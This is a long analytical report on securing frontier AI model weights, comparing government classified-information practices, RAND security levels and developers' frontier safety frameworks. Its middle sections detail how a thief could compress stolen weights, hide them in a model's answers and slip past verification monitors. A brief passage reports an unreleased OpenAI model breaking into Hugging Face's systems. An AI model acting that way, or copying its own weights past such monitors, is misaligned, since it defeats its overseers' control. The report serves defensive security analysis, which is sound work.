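A manufacturer can deliberately sabotage the security equipment it sells. For decades, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company whose rigged encryption machines let them read other governments' messages. RAND lists the operation as an example of a supply chain attack. Using two suppliers helps against this kind of sabotage, unless the same intelligence service has compromised both.

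The devices also have to block all traffic when they fail, or a fault would expose the data. This makes the link less reliable. A link between two sites needs four devices, two at each end. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, the link will be down for about 35 hours a year. Backup devices would reduce the downtime, but the draft doesn't yet specify how to arrange them.

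A private developer can copy the government's rules but can't buy everything the government uses to meet them. Companies that don't contract with the government can't get the encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the one in the draft, and they can't use the government's programme of trusted chip factories.

### Clearances without a government

A security clearance is the government's decision that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Applicants report their foreign contacts, finances, past addresses and other details on a long form, the SF-86. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. A cleared person may still see only the secrets their job requires.

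The draft's five private sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, imitate this system. At the first two levels, employees sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring, and the company periodically checks their criminal records and audits their accounts. At SenL-3, employees must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, they must give notice of travel. At SenL-5, custodians of the weights also accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

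The draft's "Private SF-86" lets a company ask candidates much the same questions as the government does, but the company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. This limit matters most for candidates trained by a foreign intelligence service, which would presumably choose people with clean public records. Any evidence against them is likely to be in government files.

Thiergart and colleagues are concerned about California's rules on personal data and background reports, and about an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as fingerprints. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which some intelligence agencies use in vetting. Personnel records can help identify disgruntled employees, but according to NIST's control catalogue, using them may raise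 significant privacy concerns.

The draft's two-person rule partly compensates for weaker vetting. Suppose a company has 20 custodians and each has a 1 percent chance of secretly working for someone else. If these chances are independent, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one is disloyal, but only a 1.7 percent chance that at least two are. The second figure would be higher in practice, because a state that has placed or recruited one custodian will probably try for another.

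Closer government involvement could help more. ClearanceJobs describes a provision in an Intelligence Authorization Act for an "AI Security Playbook" covering insider threats and the protection of weights, and compares it to clearance policy. The playbook would advise companies, but presumably wouldn't let them search intelligence records.

Foreign staff are harder to screen because the US government normally grants clearances only to American citizens, while AI companies recruit worldwide. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled what would count as equivalent screening for people from other countries or for staff in foreign offices. A developer that excluded all foreign staff would lose some of its best researchers. Citizenship is also a poor test of loyalty. Ana Montes, for example, was an American citizen who spied for Cuba while working at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

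Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends technology control plans, which companies already use to comply with export rules. Under those rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A control plan sets out who may use which technology and under what conditions, so most foreign employees can do their jobs while the company restricts the few cases that need a licence. Access to a developer's internal models may need one, since these models are typically more capable and less constrained than public ones. But a control plan doesn't establish whether anyone is trustworthy, so it can't replace vetting for the people who look after the weights.

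### How well the rules fit an AI data centre

The rules for classified information were developed for documents and fairly small groups of cleared users. A frontier developer may have tens of thousands of AI chips working on one training run and engineers who change the code every day. Its paying customers include people it knows nothing about.

The contrast between protecting classified information and securing AI data centres is easy to exaggerate. American nuclear weapons laboratories have run classified supercomputers for decades, and these are a much closer match for an AI data centre than paper records are. NIST's draft SP 800-239 uses high-performance computing as its model for AI data centre security, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

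In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation examined how well widely used security standards suit data centres that train frontier models. It reviewed NIST's general catalogues and AI guidance, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit framework and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists. The study compared documents and did not test any site's security. It covered only data centres with one owner and one user, so it did not address the extra problems of serving customers.

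The foundation found that many existing controls still apply and are essential. But they weren't designed for AI training, and the most serious gaps are inside the cluster. An ordinary data centre concentrates its defences on traffic entering and leaving. During training, most traffic moves very fast between the AI chips, and there may be no point where a security device can inspect it. A company that follows a standard written for offices could therefore guard its internet connection well and still miss an attacker moving from chip to chip.

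The management network is another weak point. It connects small computers inside the servers that let administrators restart the servers, change their settings or replace their firmware remotely. An attacker who controls this network could take over much of the cluster without touching the training software. The foundation recommends protecting it as strictly as the company's most privileged systems.

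Existing standards also don't account for checkpoints being portable copies of a model. A company might class them as routine backups and give too many people access. It can fix this fairly easily by putting checkpoint storage under the same controls as the finished weights.

Responding to an attack is more difficult because security staff would often want to disconnect suspicious machines, which can halt a training run. For a cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a one-day stop costs $4.8 million. The foundation wants developers to plan in advance for events such as stolen weights or tampered checkpoints, so that nobody has to decide during an incident whether a warning justifies that cost.

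Of these gaps, classified standards best address leaked emissions, which TEMPEST rules cover. The foundation found that data centre standards rarely include adequate protection against such emissions unless they are written for classified sites. Classified standards do little about traffic between chips or the management network. IL6 is based on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, one of the documents the foundation examined, so it probably shares some of the same gaps.

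Serving customers is a further difficulty, because classified systems don't accept requests from the public. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built Level 5 sites for running trained models, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. Experience with classified systems doesn't prove that this design would work for a public service.

Government secrets also leak despite these rules. Besides Montes, RAND cites Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years. Both had clearances. A company without the government's investigators and files is unlikely to catch a spy sooner. In 2008 Agent.btz, a malicious program that spread on USB drives, reached classified American military networks. These cases don't show how often the rules fail, because nobody outside government can count the attempts the rules stopped.

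The spy cases are also an imperfect guide to how weights might be stolen. Montes memorised documents at work and typed them up at home, but nobody could memorise a model's weights. The Agent.btz malware is a more relevant warning for AI developers.

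## Protecting weights in training, storage and worldwide serving

Many copies of a frontier model exist long before its release, and a thief needs only one. RAND wrote its security levels with five environments in mind: training, research on the trained model, the developer's own use, public access over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. Developers don't publish how many copies they keep, so any count has to be an illustration. A hypothetical model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill a 4-terabyte file.

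### Where the copies accumulate

During training, engineers save checkpoints so that they can resume after a fault. If they save a 4-terabyte checkpoint every six hours for 100 days, they write 400 files, or 1.6 petabytes. The early ones are worth little, but the last few dozen may be nearly as good as the finished model. The engineers who run the training and the people who administer the storage can access these files. A limit on outgoing data is the hardest control to apply here, because the chips need to save checkpoints quickly. Writing one in five minutes takes about 13 gigabytes a second. Any limit therefore has to apply to data leaving the chips and their storage as a group, not to data moving between them.

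Researchers then fine-tune the trained model, and each experiment that changes all the weights produces another 4-terabyte file. A team that keeps five versions a week has 260 after a year. Some may be more dangerous than the released model, for instance if researchers removed the model's refusals to test what it can do. RAND's Level 3 limits how many people have access and requires them to work through permitted interfaces. The interfaces are probably the hardest requirement to meet, because researchers keep needing operations that nobody has approved yet.

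For internal use, a few running copies of the model may be enough. Most employees send it questions without accessing the weights, though the engineers who run the service can access them. Limiting the model's output is difficult because AI agents that write code or run experiments can produce far more text than a person would read, and staff will want the developer to raise any limit.

Serving the public requires the most copies of the weights, because every group of chips that answers requests holds the complete weights in memory. If each group spans eight servers, 10,000 servers hold 1,250 copies, and each data centre also stores at least one. The developer's engineers can access these copies, and the cloud provider's administrators may be able to as well. Confidential computing can block the administrators' access, and Anthropic treats it as one component of its weight security.

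The hardest task in public serving is protecting every copy equally well. elsiejang1 points out in the newsletter post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic uses all three major cloud providers and chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. Each kind of chip has its own security design, so an attacker can look for the weakest combination of chip and data centre. Google's chips did not yet support confidential computing when the post appeared.

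A customer that runs the model on its own premises may have only one copy, but its staff control the building and the machines. NVIDIA has published a design in which the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights and both sides can verify that the model runs in an approved confidential environment. Physical protection is the hardest control here because commercial confidential computing doesn't protect against someone who takes the hardware apart, and this customer can do that in private.

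### How long a copy takes to leave

An outbound bandwidth limit doesn't keep intruders out. It slows them down, so that defenders have time to notice. The time a theft takes is

t = S / (c × B)

where S is the size of the file, c is how many times smaller the attacker can make it, and B is the permitted rate. At 100 kilobytes a second, about 33 pages of plain text, the 4-terabyte file takes 40 million seconds, or 463 days. If the attacker first compresses it 16-fold, it takes 29 days. To get the 463 days back, the developer would have to cut the limit to about two pages a second.

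The formula assumes a single limit. If the developer has 20 sites, each with its own limit of 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder with access to all of them can take a different twentieth of the file from each. This cuts the 463 days to 23 and the 29 days to about 35 hours. A developer therefore has to set one limit for all sites combined, and apply it to the management network too.

### How far weights can shrink

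Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model must work quickly and well straight away, whereas a thief can accept a file that needs weeks of repair. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much difference this makes.

Researchers compressed a model by dividing each layer's weights into small groups and finding a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook. Rather than the weights themselves, the compressed file records which codebook entry is closest to each group. The researchers then repeated the process on the remaining errors one to four times. To recover the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the codebook and trained them further.

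In their main result, Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They then repaired it with a billion tokens of training, about 0.01 percent of what the original model needed. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6 percent, about the same as guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file. The researchers call the compression 16-fold, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. At 14-fold, the theft in the example would take 33 days instead of 29.

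The method did worse on Qwen2-7B, which has seven billion weights. Compressing it to 1.5 bits per weight lowered its MMLU score from 70.5 to 48.5 percent. But the repair used only a twentieth as much training, so it's hard to tell whether the larger model was more difficult to compress or needed more repair.

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They found that they could shrink Llama-3-70B about 160-fold with little numerical error in the weights, which would cut the 463 days to three. They didn't test whether the restored model still worked, so this is much weaker evidence than the result for the small model. RAND's 2024 advice to treat weights as at least ten times smaller than the file looks reasonable given the tested result, but a factor of ten would be far too low if 160-fold compression works.

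The study also estimates how long a theft from a public service would take. The attacker has already taken over the server but has to hide the stolen data inside the model's answers, because the developer inspects all outgoing traffic. RAND's Level 3 limits the number of requests per account, so one account wouldn't get far. Brown and colleagues assume up to 200,000 fake accounts, or 0.2 percent of 100 million daily users, and that stolen data make up at most a tenth of what those accounts receive. The model is 3.6 terabytes. Putting their upper estimates into their formula gives these times:

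| What an average user receives each day | Data per user | Full file | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The 32-fold figure goes beyond what the experiments support. At roughly 28-fold, the small model's MMLU score had already fallen to 48.4 percent. At 16-fold, the times in the last column would double.

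Brown and colleagues assume that defenders have a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day. For a text-only service, compressing the weights 32-fold then raises the attacker's chance of finishing undetected from 0.2 percent to 83 percent. They keep the daily chance of detection the same however fast the attacker works, although a faster leak should be easier to spot. They also leave out the computing needed to compress the weights on the server, which might expose the attacker.

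The kind of output a service sends its users matters even more than compression. Images and voice often come from separate programs, so Brown and colleagues suggest running those programs on other machines. Then only text has to leave the servers that hold the language model's weights, and the developer can set a much lower limit on outgoing data there.

They also tested three ways of changing the weights. One was to fine-tune a model so that its weights were less alike and therefore harder to compress. This increased the compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent, which would extend the 29 days to 32 at most.

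Another defence was to keep rearranging the weights in a way that doesn't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. An attacker can largely undo this with a standard matrix calculation. Brown and colleagues easily recovered a useful layer, but restoring the whole model at once was much harder, so the defence might still take a thief some effort to overcome.

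Brown and colleagues thought a hidden watermark was the most promising of the three. It stores a 128-bit message in one layer, recording when and where that copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary fine-tuning. A watermark can't prevent theft, but a developer with 1,250 copies could use it to identify which one had leaked. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose, and they report no test of whether it survives their own compression, which discards much of the fine detail in the weights.

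### Why serving customers sets a minimum rate

A developer can't set the limit below what its customers need. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, a limit of 100 kilobytes a second can serve at most 288,000 people, even if they spread their use evenly over the day. Serving 100 million people takes about 35 megabytes a second. An intruder who could use all that capacity would get the 4-terabyte file out in 32 hours, or in two hours after 16-fold compression.

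A company's own staff need much less bandwidth. If 5,000 employees each receive 100 pages a day, the average is 17 kilobytes a second. At that rate, the full file would take more than seven years to transfer and the compressed one 167 days. A research interface can be even slower. At 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's example limits for Level 3, the full file would take over 1,100 years.

These differences may explain some of the "heated debate" about rate limits that RAND recorded among its experts. RAND doesn't report each side's reasoning, but an expert picturing a researcher at a terminal could easily think such limits useful and easy to impose, while one picturing a chatbot with 100 million users could think the opposite. The experts may also have assumed different rates of compression, which can change the amount of data a thief must move by a factor of ten or more.

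The developer can use compression too. Brown and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt to compress the model's answers before they leave the servers, so that serving the same number of customers takes less bandwidth. Ordinary English text compresses considerably, but not enough to close the gap between 35 megabytes and 100 kilobytes a second.

### Checking that the answers came from the model

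If a public service has to allow a lot of traffic, the developer can still try to reduce how much of it an intruder can use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by repeating some of the model's computations on a second server.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one, using numbers that look random but come from a known starting value, called a seed. A second server with the same weights, question and seed should pick the same tokens. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of those tokens, so the developer logs every question, answer and seed, and a trusted server checks a random sample for such changes. Checking an answer takes less server time than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once.

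The two servers won't always agree, even when nobody has interfered. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling, and this can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each token would be if rounding were the only cause, and flag the unlikely ones. To avoid detection, an intruder has to hide data in the choices between nearly tied tokens, which can carry much less data.

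Rinberg and colleagues calculate that for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, less than 0.5 percent of the traffic could still carry stolen data. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. This assumes the thief doesn't compress the weights, and 16-fold compression would cut 200 days to less than two weeks. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since the researchers give it as below 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another.

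The method works only if the intruder can't tamper with the logs or the second server, can't predict which answers will be checked, and has no other way to get data out. The second server also needs its own copy of the weights, though it can be isolated from the internet because it doesn't serve customers.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that it is hard to turn these flags into a usable alarm. They set the alarm to go off at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous. It went off in at least 98 percent of the test series that contained only innocent answers, and missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed. The earlier work hadn't specified how to combine evidence from many answers, so this alarm rule was one possible interpretation of the method.

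Their own method measures how often innocent answers contain each kind of mismatch, then checks for an excess, accumulating evidence from one answer to the next. They prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 percent as long as the traffic and servers resemble those used for calibration. In tests on four open models, the method raised no false alarms and caught every intruder who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

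An intruder who knows the seed can see where the near-ties are and change only those tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the new method caught none of these attacks within 250 answers, even when the intruder leaked 0.03 bits per token. Longer monitoring might catch some of them, but that model's ordinary rounding errors could keep hiding them.

Even so, at 0.03 bits per token, stealing the 4-terabyte model, compressed 16-fold, would take about 66 trillion tokens. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At that volume, the theft would take 16 months even if the intruder controlled every answer. With ten times the traffic, it would take seven weeks.

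Encryption keys are more exposed than the weights, as they are with leaked radio signals. Leaking a 256-bit key through a model's answers would take only about 8,400 tokens, so the developer has to keep keys where the software that writes the answers can't read them.

### A data centre that only runs finished models

Another approach is to give up some uses of a model in return for stronger protection. RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centres, intended to meet Level 5, does this by including only the features needed to run a trained model.

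The design divides the site into strictly separated parts, so that an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. Data diodes let data pass between parts in only one direction, which leaves an intruder no return path. RAND also calls for formally verifying the protocols the parts use to communicate.

Diodes alone can't stop an intruder from hiding data in the answers, because the answers still have to leave the building. A site like this would presumably also need a limit on outbound bandwidth, and checking the answers would help.

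RAND lists three constraints on using these sites: limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These rule out most of a frontier developer's work, because researchers change their code every day and a public chatbot may need to search the web or use other companies' software. Weekly software updates would make even a simple public service awkward to run there. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be much better suited to an intelligence agency that wants to analyse its own documents with the same model for a year.

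According to RAND, developers could build such a site now with proven technology. Its 2024 conclusion that nobody could yet reach Level 5 concerned internet-connected systems built from ordinary products. The new design avoids much of the difficulty of securing those systems by restricting connections and using purpose-built parts. RAND still recommends detailed design work and prototypes, so its claim remains untested.

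### Training one model at several sites

Bandwidth limits also make it hard to train a model across several sites, because the updates that sites exchange are normally about as large as the model. At 100 kilobytes a second, sending one update for the 4-terabyte model would take 463 days, as long as stealing the model. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires encrypted disks for transfers above the limit.

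The developer would have to compress each update about 460-fold to send one a day over that connection. Raising the connection's limit instead would give a thief the same extra capacity. Multi-site training over a limited connection is therefore safe only if the developer can compress updates much further than a thief can compress weights.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using this conflict to help enforce a treaty that limits training. Inspectors could put a group of, for example, 128 chips behind a slow outside connection. The chips could still answer questions in text but couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run spread over many sites. This proposal also supports the concern that the draft's limits could make multi-site training impossible.

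Thiergart and colleagues mention only one workaround, a daily exchange by disk, and it is for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well. Sites can generate and score attempts separately, so they may be able to wait longer between exchanges than in ordinary training, where chips usually share updates at every step.

Even if that works, the disks create risks of their own. If three sites each sent a daily update to the other two, couriers would make more than 2,000 deliveries a year. The disks would be encrypted and would normally hold updates instead of weights, but each could hold a complete model. A dishonest employee could put the weights on one, so staff would have to check every disk before it left. Sending a finished model to the data centres that serve customers is much easier, since each site needs only one delivery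 per version.

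## The developers' own security tiers

RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, while developers usually base theirs on what the model can do. They test it for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards once it reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic, whose first policy dates from September 2023, calls these promises "if-then" commitments. Some of the safeguards guard against misuse by customers, and others against theft of the weights.

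The company writes the policy's thresholds, chooses the tests and decides whether its own security is good enough. Outsiders can often learn the most from which attackers the policy covers and which it leaves out.

### Whom Anthropic's ASL-3 is meant to stop

Anthropic calls its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 security, the earlier baseline, was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 applies once a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Until 2026, the ability to automate entry-level AI research also triggered ASL-3's security requirements.

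Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it hadn't established that the model needed the tier. It used the tier anyway because tests take longer to interpret when a model is close to the threshold, and because it wanted practice with the protections before they became compulsory.

The security half of ASL-3 should leave Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Most attackers are weak, so the strength of this protection depends on which ones it covers. Anthropic's list includes political hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that use general techniques against many targets. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build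 new attacks around zero-days.

Anthropic leaves states out of ASL-3 because it expects further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. This is reasonable for weapons, because a government with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that helps novices. But it doesn't address rivalry between states, since a government that wants to catch up in AI would gain a whole frontier model by stealing the weights. ASL-3 therefore addresses misuse, which is only one reason to guard weights.

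Anthropic promises to guard against "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones, which excludes more people than the wording suggests. It counts insiders as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The promise therefore covers an office manager who tries to steal the weights, but not a bribed engineer on the model team.

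Earlier versions of the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. It gives two reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). First, the weapons threat it worries about involves many people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards) is more likely to lead to that than theft. Second, few employees could steal the weights, so they don't change the overall risk much.

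Even if the argument about likelihood is right, a leak by an employee is harder to undo than a jailbreak. Anthropic aims to block a newly found jailbreak within days or weeks, but it can't recall model weights that an employee has published. A single leak would give everyone with suitable hardware a model without safeguards.

Anthropic's ASL-3 covers corporate spies but not insiders with access, a distinction that is harder to draw at cloud providers. Their administrators may have access to the weights, and some providers also develop competing models. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but it is unclear whether a dishonest administrator at a partner counts as a corporate spy or an insider.

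### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

Anthropic reports adding more than 100 controls to its existing ones and describes four in some detail. It considers one of the four, a limit on outbound bandwidth, experimental. The limit was still preliminary in May 2025, and its most immediate benefit was that staff had to learn what data normally left the protected systems, which made unusual transfers easier to notice. Anthropic expected to lower the limit until an intruder would probably be caught before they finished copying the weights. It also saw the limit as preparation for an air gap, in case one became necessary.

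Anthropic hasn't published the rate, so outsiders can't estimate how long a theft would take. At one megabyte a second, ten times the rate in the earlier example, a thief could take the 4-terabyte model, once compressed, in about three days instead of 29.

Two-party control, which Anthropic had already described in 2023, requires a second person to approve each request for access to the weights. This is one of the main defences against a bribed engineer. Anthropic has therefore built some protection against the insiders that its standard excludes, but the exclusion means Anthropic doesn't promise that this protection will be enough.

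The other two controls deal with software. Company devices run only approved programs, which Anthropic says blocks less sophisticated malware. Changes to sensitive code need extra reviews and a digital signature that identifies their author. Claude helps review routine changes, mainly in less sensitive files.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a longer, non-binding plan. Anthropic (2026) still lists the plan's measures, which include fake model weights as bait, office sweeps for listening devices, and research tools that don't give direct access to the weights. The 2025 report confirms the use of bait but doesn't mention the research tools, which correspond to one of RAND's most demanding requirements for Level 3.

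Security and "security-adjacent" jobs made up 5.2 percent of Anthropic's staff, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that the standard expected and just above RAND's 5 percent for Level 3. The company had several outside certifications, and auditors had suggested improvements to its initial design. It also said it was still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls. An attacker needs only one that leads to the weights, and the company doesn't say how many remained.

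### What version 3 kept and dropped

Anthropic rewrote its policy on February 24, 2026, and has revised it several times since. The current version appears to be 3.4, in force since July 8. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but no longer defines stricter tiers for future models. Anthropic found lists of future controls too rigid and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk.

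In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic promises to keep its protections as rigorous as they are now but says it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. RAND defines its levels by effectiveness, so a company could keep every control in place and still drop a level as criminals acquire better tools.

The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are close for models that help novices with known kinds of weapons, but differ much more at higher thresholds.

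One of these thresholds concerns new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such a model "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

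The highest threshold is automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation had plausibly caused much of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models' effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

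Anthropic recommends that the industry protect these models at roughly Level 4 too, and adds that even the chief executive shouldn't be able to use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to finish ambitious security research projects, keep central records of all critical development work, and use AI to search those records for signs of theft or sabotage. The policy says that Anthropic can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

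The recommendation also makes an unusual exception for members of a credible safety regime. Anthropic would calibrate security to the strongest attackers outside the regime, so member companies or countries wouldn't need to guard their model weights against one another. That could make Level 4 cheaper if the major powers reached an agreement, although a state could keep spying after signing one.

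Anthropic's roadmap aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, but the company thinks a model could automate research as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much working behind an air gap would reduce productivity, though they lacked matching physical security. It planned to start running some finished models in isolated environments soon.

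### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a Critical model can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in many hardened systems without human help. Someone who stole a Critical model could use it to attack other developers' weights.

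According to the online analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the High capability level triggers security controls in all three areas. OpenAI describes these controls in general terms, such as layered defences, restricted access and audits. It doesn't say which class of attacker they should stop, such as an employee with access or a state.

The same analysis found that OpenAI hadn't yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

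OpenAI had already begun to tighten its controls by monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff, who can interrupt a dangerous action. OpenAI also planned to give outside testers a list of recommended security controls. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened the safeguards.

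OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on September 1 (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). It began a limited release two days later and restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Most of these measures are meant to contain the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. A monitor that catches Astra attacking another computer may also catch it copying its own weights, but would do little to stop a thief who takes a disk or logs in to the storage system with a stolen password. The controls for Astra may therefore be much stricter than those for earlier models without raising OpenAI's level on RAND's scale.

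### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind relies on RAND's levels most directly. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it recommends a RAND level for each capability threshold. Models that give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation call for security generally in line with Level 2. Models that substantially speed up AI research call for Level 3, and models that can fully automate it call for Level 4.

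Anthropic requires ASL-3, which should stop organised criminals, for a model that helps novices make biological weapons. For a similar danger, Google DeepMind recommends Level 2, whose threat model doesn't include organised crime or any insiders. Google's actual security may well exceed Level 2, since the company has long experience of state hackers, but the recommendation doesn't require it.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) defines its tiers by what a model would let somebody do. A High model significantly helps an attacker carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and a Critical model makes possible an attack that couldn't otherwise happen. Meta promises to limit access to both kinds of model and protect them against theft, but it promises to protect Critical models only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. It doesn't specify which class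 of attacker the protection should stop.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) has a single standard instead of tiers. Its security should keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That rules out states, and the wording doesn't settle whether an employee counts.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft promises to protect High-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, which is very close to RAND's wording for Level 3. For Critical models, Microsoft says security practices still need to mature, and it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth. In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025), Amazon promises to prevent unauthorized access to the weights of models that cross its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or automated research, but it doesn't say how capable an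 intruder it has in mind.

### How the tiers compare with RAND's levels

The table compares the developers' goals. "Company" means the developer names the RAND level, and "outside reading" means the match is inferred from the attackers or aims the developer describes.

| Developer and tier | Trigger | Closest RAND level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-2 | Earlier baseline | SL2 | Outside reading |
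| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Significant help to novices with chemical or biological weapons | SL3, minus insiders who can reach the weights | Outside reading |
| Anthropic, advice to the industry | New weapons of this kind, or automated AI research | SL4 | Company ("roughly"), but not a promise |
| OpenAI, High | Serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or AI research | Unclear | No attacker named |
| OpenAI, Critical | For example, zero-days in many hardened systems without human help | Unclear | No level specified in 2025 |
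| Google DeepMind | Serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2 | Company (recommendation) |
| Google DeepMind | Much faster AI research | SL3 | Company (recommendation) |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automated AI research | SL4 | Company (recommendation) |
| Meta, High and Critical | Significant or unique help with a catastrophic attack | Unclear | No attacker named |
| xAI | None; one standard | SL3, possibly minus insiders | Outside reading |
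| Microsoft, High | High risk from weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy | SL3 | Outside reading |
| Microsoft, Critical | Critical risk in the same areas | Above SL3 | Outside reading |
| Amazon | Critical ability in weapons, cyberattacks or automated research | Unclear | No attacker named |

A match in this table doesn't mean the company has the measures on RAND's list, which is only one way to reach the goal. Microsoft, for example, can aim to stop criminals and insiders without adopting RAND's limits on how many people have access. Its framework isn't detailed enough to show whether it has a better method or has overlooked something.

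A company can also adopt measures from a security level without sharing that level's goal. Anthropic's two-party control belongs with RAND's Level 3 defences against insiders, even though ASL-3 excludes the insiders this control would be most useful against. Anthropic's standard cites the RAND report as guidance to follow where appropriate, but doesn't claim to have reached a particular level. Outside organisations have tried to grade what these frameworks achieve in practice, and the company with the most detailed text doesn't always get the best grade.

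### What happens if security falls short

Several of the promises concern release. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and Amazon promises not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. These promises do little against theft, since a company could keep them while a poorly protected checkpoint sat in storage for months. Promises about development are more useful against theft. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of Critical models, Microsoft says it will pause development if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk, and Meta says it will stop developing a Critical model until it can reduce the danger.

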